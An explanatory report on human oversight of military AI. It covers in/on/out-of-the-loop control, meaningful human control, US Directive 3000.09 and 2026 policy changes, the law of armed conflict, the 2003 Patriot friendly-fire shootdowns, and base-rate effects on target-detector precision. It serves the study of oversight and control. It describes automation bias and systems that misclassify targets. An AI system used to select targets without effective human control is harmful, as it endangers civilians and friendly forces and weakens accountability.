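# Human oversight of military AI systems: defining the context of use, detecting change and keeping operators' judgement effective

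## What human oversight of a military AI system involves

Human oversight of a military AI system means monitoring the system in use and intervening when its output, or the way someone uses it, threatens to cause harm. Armed forces use such systems to plan supplies, search sensor data, suggest targets and, in some weapons, open fire. Engineers build and test each system for particular conditions, but in war those conditions change, and opponents deliberately try to change them.

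Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate activity made up of monitoring and intervention, and they judge it by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has assigned the duty to particular people and trained them for it. By this standard, someone who watches a screen all shift but could not have prevented any errors is not providing oversight, even if their title is overseer.

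### The systems and the people around them

A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a decision that a person then makes. A logistics officer planning a supply convoy might use one that ranks roads by the risk of ambush. The officer considers the ranking along with what the drivers reported that morning, then picks a road. In targeting, such software may flag possible missile launchers in drone video or rank sites for attack.

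An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. In air defence, for example, when missiles arrive too fast for discussion, the crew of a Patriot battery (a US ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles) can set it to fire on what it classifies as a threat unless they stop it. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of a UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons, provisionally gives a similar definition, describing a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. A weapon still counts under this definition if a person set the target parameters beforehand.

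The difference between the two kinds of system matters less for oversight than it seems to. A commander who strikes the top-ranked target without looking further has let the system choose the target, just as the Patriot crew has.

Four groups of people deal with either kind. Developers choose the training data and build the model. Testers measure how well it works and under which conditions. Operators run it on a mission and read its output. Commanders decide whether to use it in a given operation, allot the time and staff for checking it, and are responsible for the consequences. The people who know about a problem tend not to be the ones with the authority to act on it. For example, a developer may know that the model fails in snow and an operator may see that it is snowing, but the commander may be the only one with the right to switch the system off.

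Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers. In real-time oversight, a person halts or overrides single outputs. Systemic oversight uses aggregate data over days or weeks and leads to retraining, redesign or a change in how people work. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. In their hospital example, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses while a safety officer watches for a decline in the model that reads the scans. In a military system, an operator might reject a single alert, while a test team reviewing a month of alerts might notice that rejections have doubled.

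### In, on and out of the loop

People who discuss military autonomy usually classify systems by the human's place in a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. Singh (2025) illustrates two of these categories with Patriot, drawing on John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led a US Army study of the human role in Patriot's attacks on friendly forces during the Iraq War. In semi-automatic mode, the operator is *in the loop* because the system does not fire until the operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, the operator is *on the loop* because the system fires unless the operator overrides it. People are *out of the loop* when nobody can approve or stop the system's action, as when a munition picks its own target and its crew cannot recall it after launch.

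These labels record what happens if the person does nothing. That matters a great deal to a crew with a failing radio link, but the labels don't show whether the person has the facts, time or skill to act sensibly.

An officer in the loop can have less control than an officer on the loop, even though "in the loop" is the stronger label, as two invented cases show. In the first, an officer in the loop must approve or reject 90 suggested targets in a three-hour shift. That leaves two minutes for each, but properly comparing a target with other imagery takes ten, so checking them all would take fifteen hours. In the second, an officer on the loop follows a single armed drone through a forty-minute search, with a live picture and a working abort command.

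Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, describe several ways a person can be present without being in control. The person may influence one part of the chain of events but not the parts that matter more. The task may amount to pushing a button by reflex when a light goes on. The person may also be unable to respond properly under pressure, or may misjudge what the machine can do. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, likewise argue that a formal veto is not enough, citing psychological research in which people without real agency grow bored and begin to approve mechanically. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this worse. Gaube and colleagues regard an illusion of control, in which people are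 responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it, as the most serious outcome.

People can, however, exercise control without a long pause for thought. Just Security, a law and policy forum, points out that a fighter pilot may have only seconds to decide, and that a usable definition of control has to fit the varied ways in which people already use weapons. Much of the pilot's control comes before those seconds, through a briefing, rules of engagement and long practice with a weapon whose behaviour is well known.

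### Meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" is the term that campaigners, lawyers and philosophers adopted for what the loop labels leave out. The principle is that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, with making the idea central to the debate through papers that argued for such control over individual attacks as a legal requirement. According to Just Security, advocates of the principle fear that nobody will be accountable for what autonomous weapons do, that people will offload the moral responsibility for killing, and that the weapons will go out of control on the battlefield.

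Scholars agreed more readily on the phrase "meaningful human control" than on what it requires. Some, including Peter Asaro, hold that an operator must make a decision close in time to each attack. Roorda argues that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before they deploy the weapon, even if no operator is involved at the moment of attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can control an outcome from a distance, through technology, but they doubt that today's procedures are enough to ensure this. They instead propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing, adapted from a theory of when people are responsible for their own everyday actions.

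Tracking requires a system's behaviour to vary with the human reasons that matter in the situation and with the facts that bear on those reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take their test for this from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which considers what a person would believe if the facts were different. For example, a system meant to detect children at a target should report children if they are there and not report any if there are none. This must hold across a wide range of situations, including ones that never came up in testing. In a well-known failure, an image classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It did well on its pictures but would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. No probabilistic model passes such a test every time, so someone must set a threshold for how much responsiveness is enough for a given purpose. The two philosophers leave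 that threshold open, and they also leave room for dispute over whose reasons count.

Tracing requires that at least one human involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold him or her to account for those effects. A responsibility gap can arise even when nobody does anything wrong. For example, the programmers may know the system's limits well but assume that commanders will take the moral decisions, while the commanders accept that duty but overrate the system because they have had too little training with it. Nobody then has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility that tracing requires.

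Closing that gap asks a lot of a commander. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before deployment:

- the weapon's range, accuracy and explosive power, and the possible presence of civilians
- its ability to comply with the law of war in that particular place
- whether the mission calls for closer human supervision
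- whether the staff could deactivate it immediately
- whether an enemy could tamper with its software or take it over
- how well trained its operators are

An attack can be wrong even under full control in this sense. A commander who knowingly sends a weapon that cannot comply with the law of war, and gets the intended result, satisfies both conditions and is plainly culpable. A more important weakness for anyone organising oversight is that the formal tracing condition covers only understanding and answerability, although Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want people who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes. An engineer who knows every limit of the system and accepts the blame for its failures could satisfy the condition without any power to stop a strike.

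Governments have preferred the looser phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which the GGE on LAWS used in its December 2025 draft. The draft listed measures to secure this, such as limits on the types of target, the duration and area of an operation and the number of engagements, together with a way to deactivate the weapon in time. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Another United Nations transcript records Turkey's delegate then saying that the report's references to human judgement and control should not be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase of use. The report is not a treaty, and a UN conference in November 2026 gave no mandate to negotiate one, in the face of US and Russian opposition, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous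 weapons* (2026). Many of the rules therefore come from national policies, such as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons.

### The Software Engineering Institute's frame

Principles of this kind still leave a project team wondering what to do on Monday morning. The Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University that works under contract to the US Department of Defense, offered a division of the work in a white paper of June 2021, *Human-Centered AI*. Its lead author was Hollen Barmer, according to the reading list in Rosenfeld Media's *Operationalizing Responsible, Human-Centered AI*. The institute's stated aim, as ExecutiveGov (2021) reported, was to have AI developed in line with the ethical principles of the Department of Defense and other agencies. Van Deusen and Dzombak (2021), in *Human-Centered AI*, a slide presentation from the same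 institute, list three focus areas:

- *Context of use and change over time.* Designers and systems must understand the users, tasks, equipment, information, surroundings and opponent with which a system is meant to work, and must sense when these change.
- *Human-machine teaming.* People and the AI system depend on each other's work, and the people can direct or correct the machine. Teams need tools, processes and practices to plan such an arrangement.
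- *Critical oversight.* People need the information, time, skill and authority to doubt an output and act on the doubt. The institute's wording is "methods, mechanisms, and mindsets", which puts habits of thought beside equipment.

Van Deusen and Dzombak also want people to be able to appeal, override and reverse any significant decision an AI system makes. All three are possible in hiring, but nobody can reverse a missile strike, so oversight of targeting depends almost entirely on people being able to override the system before the weapon hits.

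Smith (2022), in *Implementing Responsible, Human-Centered AI*, names three sources of complexity that make context hard to define: the surroundings, human capabilities and the capabilities of the AI system. The surroundings include weather, civilians and the enemy's efforts to hide. Human capabilities vary with training and fatigue, so the same operator supervises differently in the tenth hour of a shift. Even an accurate measurement of the AI system's capabilities can mislead if it describes a different task from the one users have. Stadelmann and colleagues give an example from industrial inspection, where a classifier is right on 95% of single images but users need to judge whole items, each consisting of up to 30 images. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one error on a 30-image item is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 78.5%.

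The three sources also shift over time. Citing the white paper, Smith asks how people and AI systems detect a shift in context, stay clear about the intent of the operation, and adapt. The AI system usually does not detect the shift. Stadelmann and colleagues explain that engineers fix most models' parameters after training and before release, and that a model will produce an answer even for inputs far from anything in its training data. They describe a hypothetical system that ranks targets by patterns from earlier conflicts. It gives one site a high score because the site resembles past hostile activity, but since the training data was collected, a civilian supply operation has begun to produce the same pattern. The software has matched the pattern correctly, but the recommendation is wrong, and it takes a person who knows the area to see why.

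People also need help noticing such shifts. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research needs, stresses continual contact between developers and users during development and after fielding, and cites clinical software that succeeded because the two groups kept consulting each other. Smith proposes that designers make a system's limitations visible so that users develop calibrated trust, meaning reliance that matches how well the system performs in the conditions at hand. People misuse a system they trust too much and leave a good one unused if they trust it too little. Experiments are needed to determine whether visible limitations produce calibrated trust in a tired crew.

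The three focus areas depend on one another, as the supply site shows. Suppose an analyst sees food trucks there. The system may have come with operating limits, which are written conditions outside which nobody should rely on it. If these specify the period and the kinds of activity that the training data covered, the analyst can show that the site falls outside them. Without written limits, the analyst has no baseline and only a hunch to set against a high score. The teaming between analyst and system also has to work. If the screen shows the score but hides the features behind it, the analyst may never connect the trucks with the ranking. And if the analyst has neither the authority to hold the strike nor a quick way to reach someone who does, the strike goes ahead even though the analyst has logged a correct observation.

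## Establishing what law and policy require

Whether an analyst may pause a strike depends partly on existing government rules. A design team has to read those rules before designing the interface, because they determine who must be able to intervene, what the tests must include and which officials must approve the finished system.

### The Pentagon's standard for human judgement

The central document for US weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The 2023 version requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

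This does not mean that a person must approve each engagement. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that people can exercise judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it by hand. The primer quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. With the right approvals, a commander who has chosen the area and time could launch a munition that finds and attacks radars by itself, if there are good grounds to expect it to behave as intended.

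Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. A Defense Department official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this, and it sets out how officials may approve autonomous weapons.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. A tester cannot measure "appropriate", but the directive attaches more concrete demands to it:

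- Trained operators can readily tell which actions they must perform and which the system will perform.
- The interface gives feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
- The weapon completes an engagement within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it breaks off or asks the operator for more input.

The directive also defines failure broadly to include human error, faulty human-machine interaction, jamming and decoys, as well as coding errors. Designers must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. The directive gives no number, so someone has to decide what level is acceptable.

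### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. So a missile that homes in on a formation the operator picked is semi-autonomous, while one sent to attack any tank of a given model in a valley is autonomous, even if both carry the same seeker. The classification of some homing missiles depends on tactics, because crews have to launch them so that the seeker is likely to find only the chosen targets when it switches on.

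Unless it is exempt, an autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both steps. The third approval comes from the under secretary for research and engineering for development, and from the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for fielding.

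Before development, the officials check that the design allows for human judgement when the force uses the weapon as planned, and that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also want test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they look for demonstrated performance, trained operators and a full legal review. They must also verify that someone is monitoring for changes in the operating environment, the data inputs and how people use the weapon.

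The exemptions from this review are wide:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- weapons that defend crewed bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects such as missiles or drones
- weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, on the same two conditions
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

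A Patriot battery that shoots down incoming missiles in automatic mode appears to fall under the exemption for defending crewed bases. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's rules on design, testing and training. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. However, the Congressional Research Service reports that the fiscal 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

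### Testing, and testing again after a change

The Department of Defense requires testers to try a weapon in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts and uses countermeasures, and to analyse any unexpected behaviour. These requirements apply to every purchasing route. A prototype counts as fielded once a unit uses it operationally, so calling it experimental does not exempt it from testing.

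The duty continues after the first operational tests. When developers change the software, testers must check that critical safety features still work. If an update creates a new operating state (the system's status at a given moment, such as searching, tracking or ready to fire), the director of operational test and evaluation can order tests of how the weapon behaves in that state. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require testing the whole weapon again. The armed service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings. If an enemy starts using better decoys, for example, the weapon may need new tests even if its code has not changed.

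A modified weapon needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved, so the rule's effectiveness depends on who judges the size of a change. If developers retrain a model every month, updates that each look minor could together make it very different from the approved version. The director who orders much of the retesting may also have far less money to carry it out, because the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

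### Software that recommends targets

The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. It also excludes any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. This last exclusion matters most for oversight because it leaves out much decision-support software.

The directive would not apply to a hypothetical detector that runs on a ground computer, searches video from an unarmed drone for missile launchers and sends alerts to an analyst. If the same detector were installed in an armed drone and cued launchers to an operator who picked the target, the drone would be a semi-autonomous weapon. The rules on design, testing and training would then apply, but the senior review would not. If the drone were allowed to fire on whatever the detector found, it would need both rounds of senior approval. The model and its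 errors could be identical in all three cases, and the least regulated version may do as much harm as the most regulated one if the analyst's commander strikes whatever the ground computer flags.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the software-driven kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions. Maps, weather forecasts and supply plans all feed into strikes, so a very broad definition would cover them too, and three officials who had to approve every such tool would soon be doing so without much thought. It would be more practical to extend the directive's testing and interface rules to software that nominates targets, and to reserve the senior review for weapons that can fire on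 their own.

Software outside the directive must still meet the Pentagon's 2020 AI ethical principles and its 2021 Responsible AI tenets. One principle requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. The law of armed conflict also applies and imposes the same duties on an attacker whether a person or a program found the target.

### What the law of armed conflict requires people to know

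The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the basic duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution as binding on its forces.

**Distinction** means directing attacks only at combatants, at civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and at military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The person who decides therefore has to know what the object is and how the enemy is using it now, and outdated records can lead to fatal mistakes. NOTUS reports that during the war in Iran US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school listed as a military facility in data that was reportedly outdated. An alert from the launcher detector poses a milder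 form of the same problem, because it shows only that something looks like a launcher, which could be a wreck or a decoy.

Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Someone has to estimate who is nearby, what the weapon will do to them and how much the target matters to the operation at that time. A detector's confidence score contains none of this information. Proportionality assessments should be very different for a launcher in an empty field and one parked beside a clinic, even if the detector gives both the same score.

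**Feasible precautions** are the steps that are practicable in the circumstances. Attackers must do what they can to verify the target, choose the weapon and timing that spare civilians most, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or the harm would be excessive. They therefore need to know which other sensors could check the target, what alternatives to the strike exist and how long they have left to call it off. The design of a system affects which precautions are feasible. If an analyst can open a second camera view with one click, they can make a check that used to take a phone call. Fewer checks are feasible when a system delivers alerts faster than anyone can examine them.

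Courts and investigators judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time, so a log of what was on the screen matters to both operators and victims. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges states that are party to the protocol to review the legality of any new weapon, means or method of warfare. Lawyers disagree about whether this covers software that only recommends targets. A design team that plans for a review anyway will not have to reconstruct its evidence later if one is required.

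### The order to revise the directive

President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it and required a review every year after that. The Congressional Research Service notes that the secretary must notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days. With yearly reviews, a three-year project may have to meet several versions, so its team should record which version each requirement came from.

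The memorandum also rescinded a Biden-era memorandum on AI in national security and gave officials the same 90 days to write a governance policy for AI in national security systems generally, not just weapons. The directive leaves out the launcher detector on its ground computer, but the new policy could cover it.

The White House argues for faster adoption of military AI. It says that earlier administrations slowed adoption with undue bureaucracy while competitors built autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight, and that AI can protect troops and allow more precise strikes. The United States similarly argued in its 2018 paper on the humanitarian benefits of autonomous weapons that automated target identification can reduce civilian casualties. Autonomous weapons could also keep working where an enemy has jammed the radio link to their operators. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican,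 told NOTUS that innovation can make a policy outdated within six months, and that the debate must consider what adversaries bring to battle. The Pentagon is already organising for rapid adoption. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials want a new command for uncrewed forces to be operating by October 2027.

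Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. Under the memorandum, commanders remain accountable, and the systems that agencies adopt must still be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllable" means that people can monitor what a system does and take corrective action.

The national security memorandum on AI requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Suppliers can therefore no longer rely on remote shutdown as a safeguard, and operators and commanders must have the means to stop the system. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) predicts that the memorandum's policies will become contract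 requirements. Suppliers' control over military AI was already contentious. Earlier in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

Within a week, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an ally might respond to such an incident by closing its bases or airspace to US forces. This would give an adversary a reason to cause one by manipulating a system the Pentagon had fielded in haste. Gallego doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyse these risks, and asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by targeting recommendations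 as well as by weapons. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the civil-liberties group EPIC, dismisses the memorandum's language on constitutional rights as lip service.

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who led the previous rewrite, is less worried. Horowitz told NOTUS that the 2023 text was meant to adapt to new technology, and trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. That trust is reasonable for faults that show up on a firing range. It is a weaker answer to Gallego's point about manipulation, because testers find that kind of weakness only if they have time to attack the system as a clever enemy would. The argument for speed applies better to the senior review than to the testing, though the exemptions and the urgent-need waiver already offer a quick route there.

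### The clauses before Congress

In June 2026 the US Senate's armed services committee added clauses on autonomous weapons and military AI to its version of the fiscal 2027 defence authorisation bill. The Arms Control Association traces most of the text to a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and substantial portions to one by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kelly aims to keep lethal force under human authority, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

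The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and specified more of what it requires. Operators would need adequate monitoring data and the ability to supervise a system, intervene and fall back on manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its selection of targets. The Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses in a central repository, and could not let AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The committee would place these conditions on a programme it supports, and it also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

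NOTUS reports that the bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI unless the process incorporates appropriate human judgement. This is the most important clause for decision-support software, and it would cover tools that the directive omits. The bill does not describe what appropriate judgement involves, so designers would face the same vagueness as before across a wider range of tools.

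None of these clauses was law in early December 2026. The House passed its version of the bill in July, and on 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated between the two chambers. That text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), includes sections on autonomous defences against small drones and on autonomy in uncrewed surface vessels. Negotiators can keep, soften or drop any clause from either chamber's bill, so a design team should work from the wording that the president signs. Until then, the committee's list is a useful guide to what Congress may ask for.

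### British, NATO and UN positions

The British Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, whose first part appeared in November 2024, applies to AI across defence, whether or not it belongs to a weapon. It would cover a British version of the launcher detector even on a ground computer. The publication implements five principles that the ministry set in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. It calls for the ministry's main organisations to have senior officers responsible for AI, and for project teams to assess ethical risks. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement", which is about as flexible as the American phrase.

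NATO's members agreed six principles of responsible use in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability is close to the Pentagon's principle on deactivating systems that behave in unintended ways. The NATO principles do not include an approval procedure like the Pentagon's, so a team building for several allies still has to satisfy each country's process.

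The UN talks have produced less that a designer can use and have not yet led to a treaty. The forum works by consensus, so a few opponents can block a binding text. The Congressional Research Service counts about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations that have called for a pre-emptive ban, which the US government does not support. In 2023 the State Department issued a separate, non-binding political declaration on responsible military AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024.

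A design team can start to collect most of the evidence for these requirements before it trains a model.

| Requirement | Origin | Evidence to prepare during design |
|---|---|---|
| People can exercise judgement over the use of force | Department of Defense directive | A list of each decision, who makes it, what they see and how long they have |
| Engagements stay within the intended time and area | Department of Defense directive | Written operating limits, with tests of what the weapon does when it reaches them |
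| Testing is realistic | Department of Defense directive | A test plan with trained crews, decoys, jamming and an opponent who adapts |
| Changes lead to new tests | Department of Defense directive | A record of the approved version, a list of changes that trigger retesting and a monitoring plan |
| Distinction | Law of armed conflict | A display of the source image, its age and any conflicting information |
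| Proportionality | Law of armed conflict | Current data on nearby civilians and weapon effects, kept separate from the confidence score |
| Feasible precautions | Law of armed conflict | Timed trials in which people check, pause and cancel a strike |
| Accountability for AI outside weapons | UK's JSP 936 | A named senior officer and an ethical risk assessment |
| Records of how the system selected targets | Senate committee's draft, not law | A time-stamped log of inputs, model version, output and the operator's response |

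## Describing the context of use

A team needs to know a system's context of use before it can write operating limits or plan realistic tests. Context-of-use analysis means identifying and recording that context. A poor description usually makes office software awkward to use, but with a weapon it can lead a crew to fire on its own side, as US Patriot crews did twice during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

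### Patriot in 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A US Patriot battery nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, heading for the battery. The battery sent out an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. It received no answer, and the crew fired, killing both airmen. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes a second case in the same campaign, in which a US Navy F/A-18 was misidentified by a Patriot system as a ballistic missile and destroyed.

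The US investigation of the Tornado's loss blamed a failure in the aircraft's transponder. It found no negligence and concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing rules, according to a Pentagon news story, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules but put more weight on how badly the rules and the computer's settings suited the situation. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the programmed criteria were based on anti-radiation missiles worldwide, which made them so broad that a Tornado coming in to land met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

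The way Patriot worked also did not suit the air traffic. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the system was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. That would make sense under heavy missile attack, but over 30 days the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 coalition sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

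Two aircraft lost in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. This is only a rough error rate, because some flights never came near a battery and others passed several, but many testers would have been happy with it. But US Patriot units carried out only 11 engagements in the campaign, so by Hawley's count 18% of them hit friendly aircraft.

Training made the mismatch worse. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), crews had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied". The crew that shot down the Tornado had practised on generic threats but not Iraqi ones, and had not practised spotting false alarms. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring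 battery. It also lacked one of the identification codes that coalition aircraft were using.

The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley says they had less than ten seconds. Either would have left very little time to check with headquarters over a relayed voice link. The British inquiry believed that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

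Hawley reviewed two decades of the Army's own human-factors work on Patriot and found that operational tests had already revealed the misclassification problem, but crews' training had not covered it. Developers assumed that operators would compensate for the errors, and nobody tested this assumption. Hawley also counts fellow human-factors researchers among those who missed the danger, which makes the account more credible. When the Army later tested software meant to correct the faults of 2003, mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft were still too frequent and the crews' training still fell short.

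### Deciding whether the task suits AI

The analysis starts before anyone chooses a model. In *AI Engineering*, Horneman, Mellinger and Ozkaya (2019) advise teams to make sure that AI both can and should solve the problem, and then to verify that no simpler option would do. Smith adds that a team should ask what improvement it expects and how it will know that this has happened. To answer the second question, the team has to measure how well people do the job now.

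In the invented example of the launcher detector, an unarmed drone films 10,000 vehicles a week in one sector, and 100 of them are missile launchers. The detector flags 90% of the launchers (its sensitivity) and 2% of the other vehicles (its false-alarm rate), so it produces 90 true alerts and 198 false ones a week.

The analyst now has 288 vehicles to examine instead of 10,000, but the system has missed ten launchers. It is useful for narrowing a search but far too unreliable for choosing targets, because its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is only 31%. If intelligence shows that the launchers fire from only four hard-surfaced sites, a fixed camera at each site may work better and fail in well-understood ways.

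Teams that overestimate what a model can do at this stage leave people with work that no one has planned for. Cummings (2023), in *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications*, calls the result a latent functionality gap and gives the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its designers relied on the safety driver to step in, but they had decided not to alert the driver when the vision system struggled to identify something ahead, and the car could not detect that the driver was distracted.

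### Observing and recording the work

Next, the team watches people do the job, preferably on a night shift and during an exercise that goes badly. Interviews and questionnaires are not enough, because operators who are new to a system's functions often "don't know what they don't know", as Hawley puts it. Written procedures can also mislead. A Patriot battery had a data link to its battalion headquarters on paper, but not in practice.

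Observation also helps show whether a fault lies with the person or the system. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a flight simulator in Austria whose pedals kept breaking, although pilots used the same pedals in real aircraft without trouble. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it brakes to a stop, but the simulator's software did not reproduce this. Without that cue, the pilots braked harder and for longer. Strengthening the pedals or reprimanding the pilots would not have addressed this cause.

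ISO 9241, the international standard on the ergonomics of human-system interaction, gives the usual elements of a context of use: users, their goals and tasks, their equipment and other resources, and the surroundings. The surroundings include the organisation as well as the weather. The standard was written for civilian products, so a military team has to add the opponent. For the launcher detector, the record should answer questions such as these:

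- **Users.** Who reads the alerts at four in the morning, and how much practice have they had at telling launchers from cranes?
- **Goals and tasks.** Does the analyst only have to find launchers, or also judge whether they are ready to fire?
- **Equipment.** Which camera does the drone carry, and what does the analyst use when the data link drops?
- **Surroundings.** What else is on these roads, and how does that change at harvest time or when refugees are moving?
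- **Opponent.** How does the enemy hide launchers now, and what could it do once it learns that software is looking for them?

### Comparing the field with the data

The team can use this record to look for gaps in the training and test data. Horneman and colleagues point out that an AI system's output depends on how well its training data matches both the problem and the current world. For the launcher detector, the team would count how many training images show each type of launcher, season, camera angle and kind of camouflage. If no image shows snow, the team has no evidence of how well the detector works in snow, even if it performs well in other conditions.

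Teams easily overlook the base rate, the share of all examined vehicles that really are launchers. It affects precision as much as the model's own error rates do:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

With 100 launchers among 10,000 vehicles, the base rate is 1% and the formula gives a precision of 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.0198), or 31%. Because launchers are rare, testers often use a more balanced set of images to get enough of them to measure sensitivity. If half of the test vehicles were launchers, the same detector would have a precision of 98%. A commander who read that figure in a test report would expect nearly every alert to be right, but in the field more than two in three would be wrong.

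The base rate can also change after fielding. If strikes destroy most of the launchers and only 20 remain among the 10,000 vehicles, the detector gives 18 true alerts and about 200 false ones, and its precision falls to about 8%. The model, its sensitivity and its false-alarm rate have not changed. To restore the old precision, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.4%.

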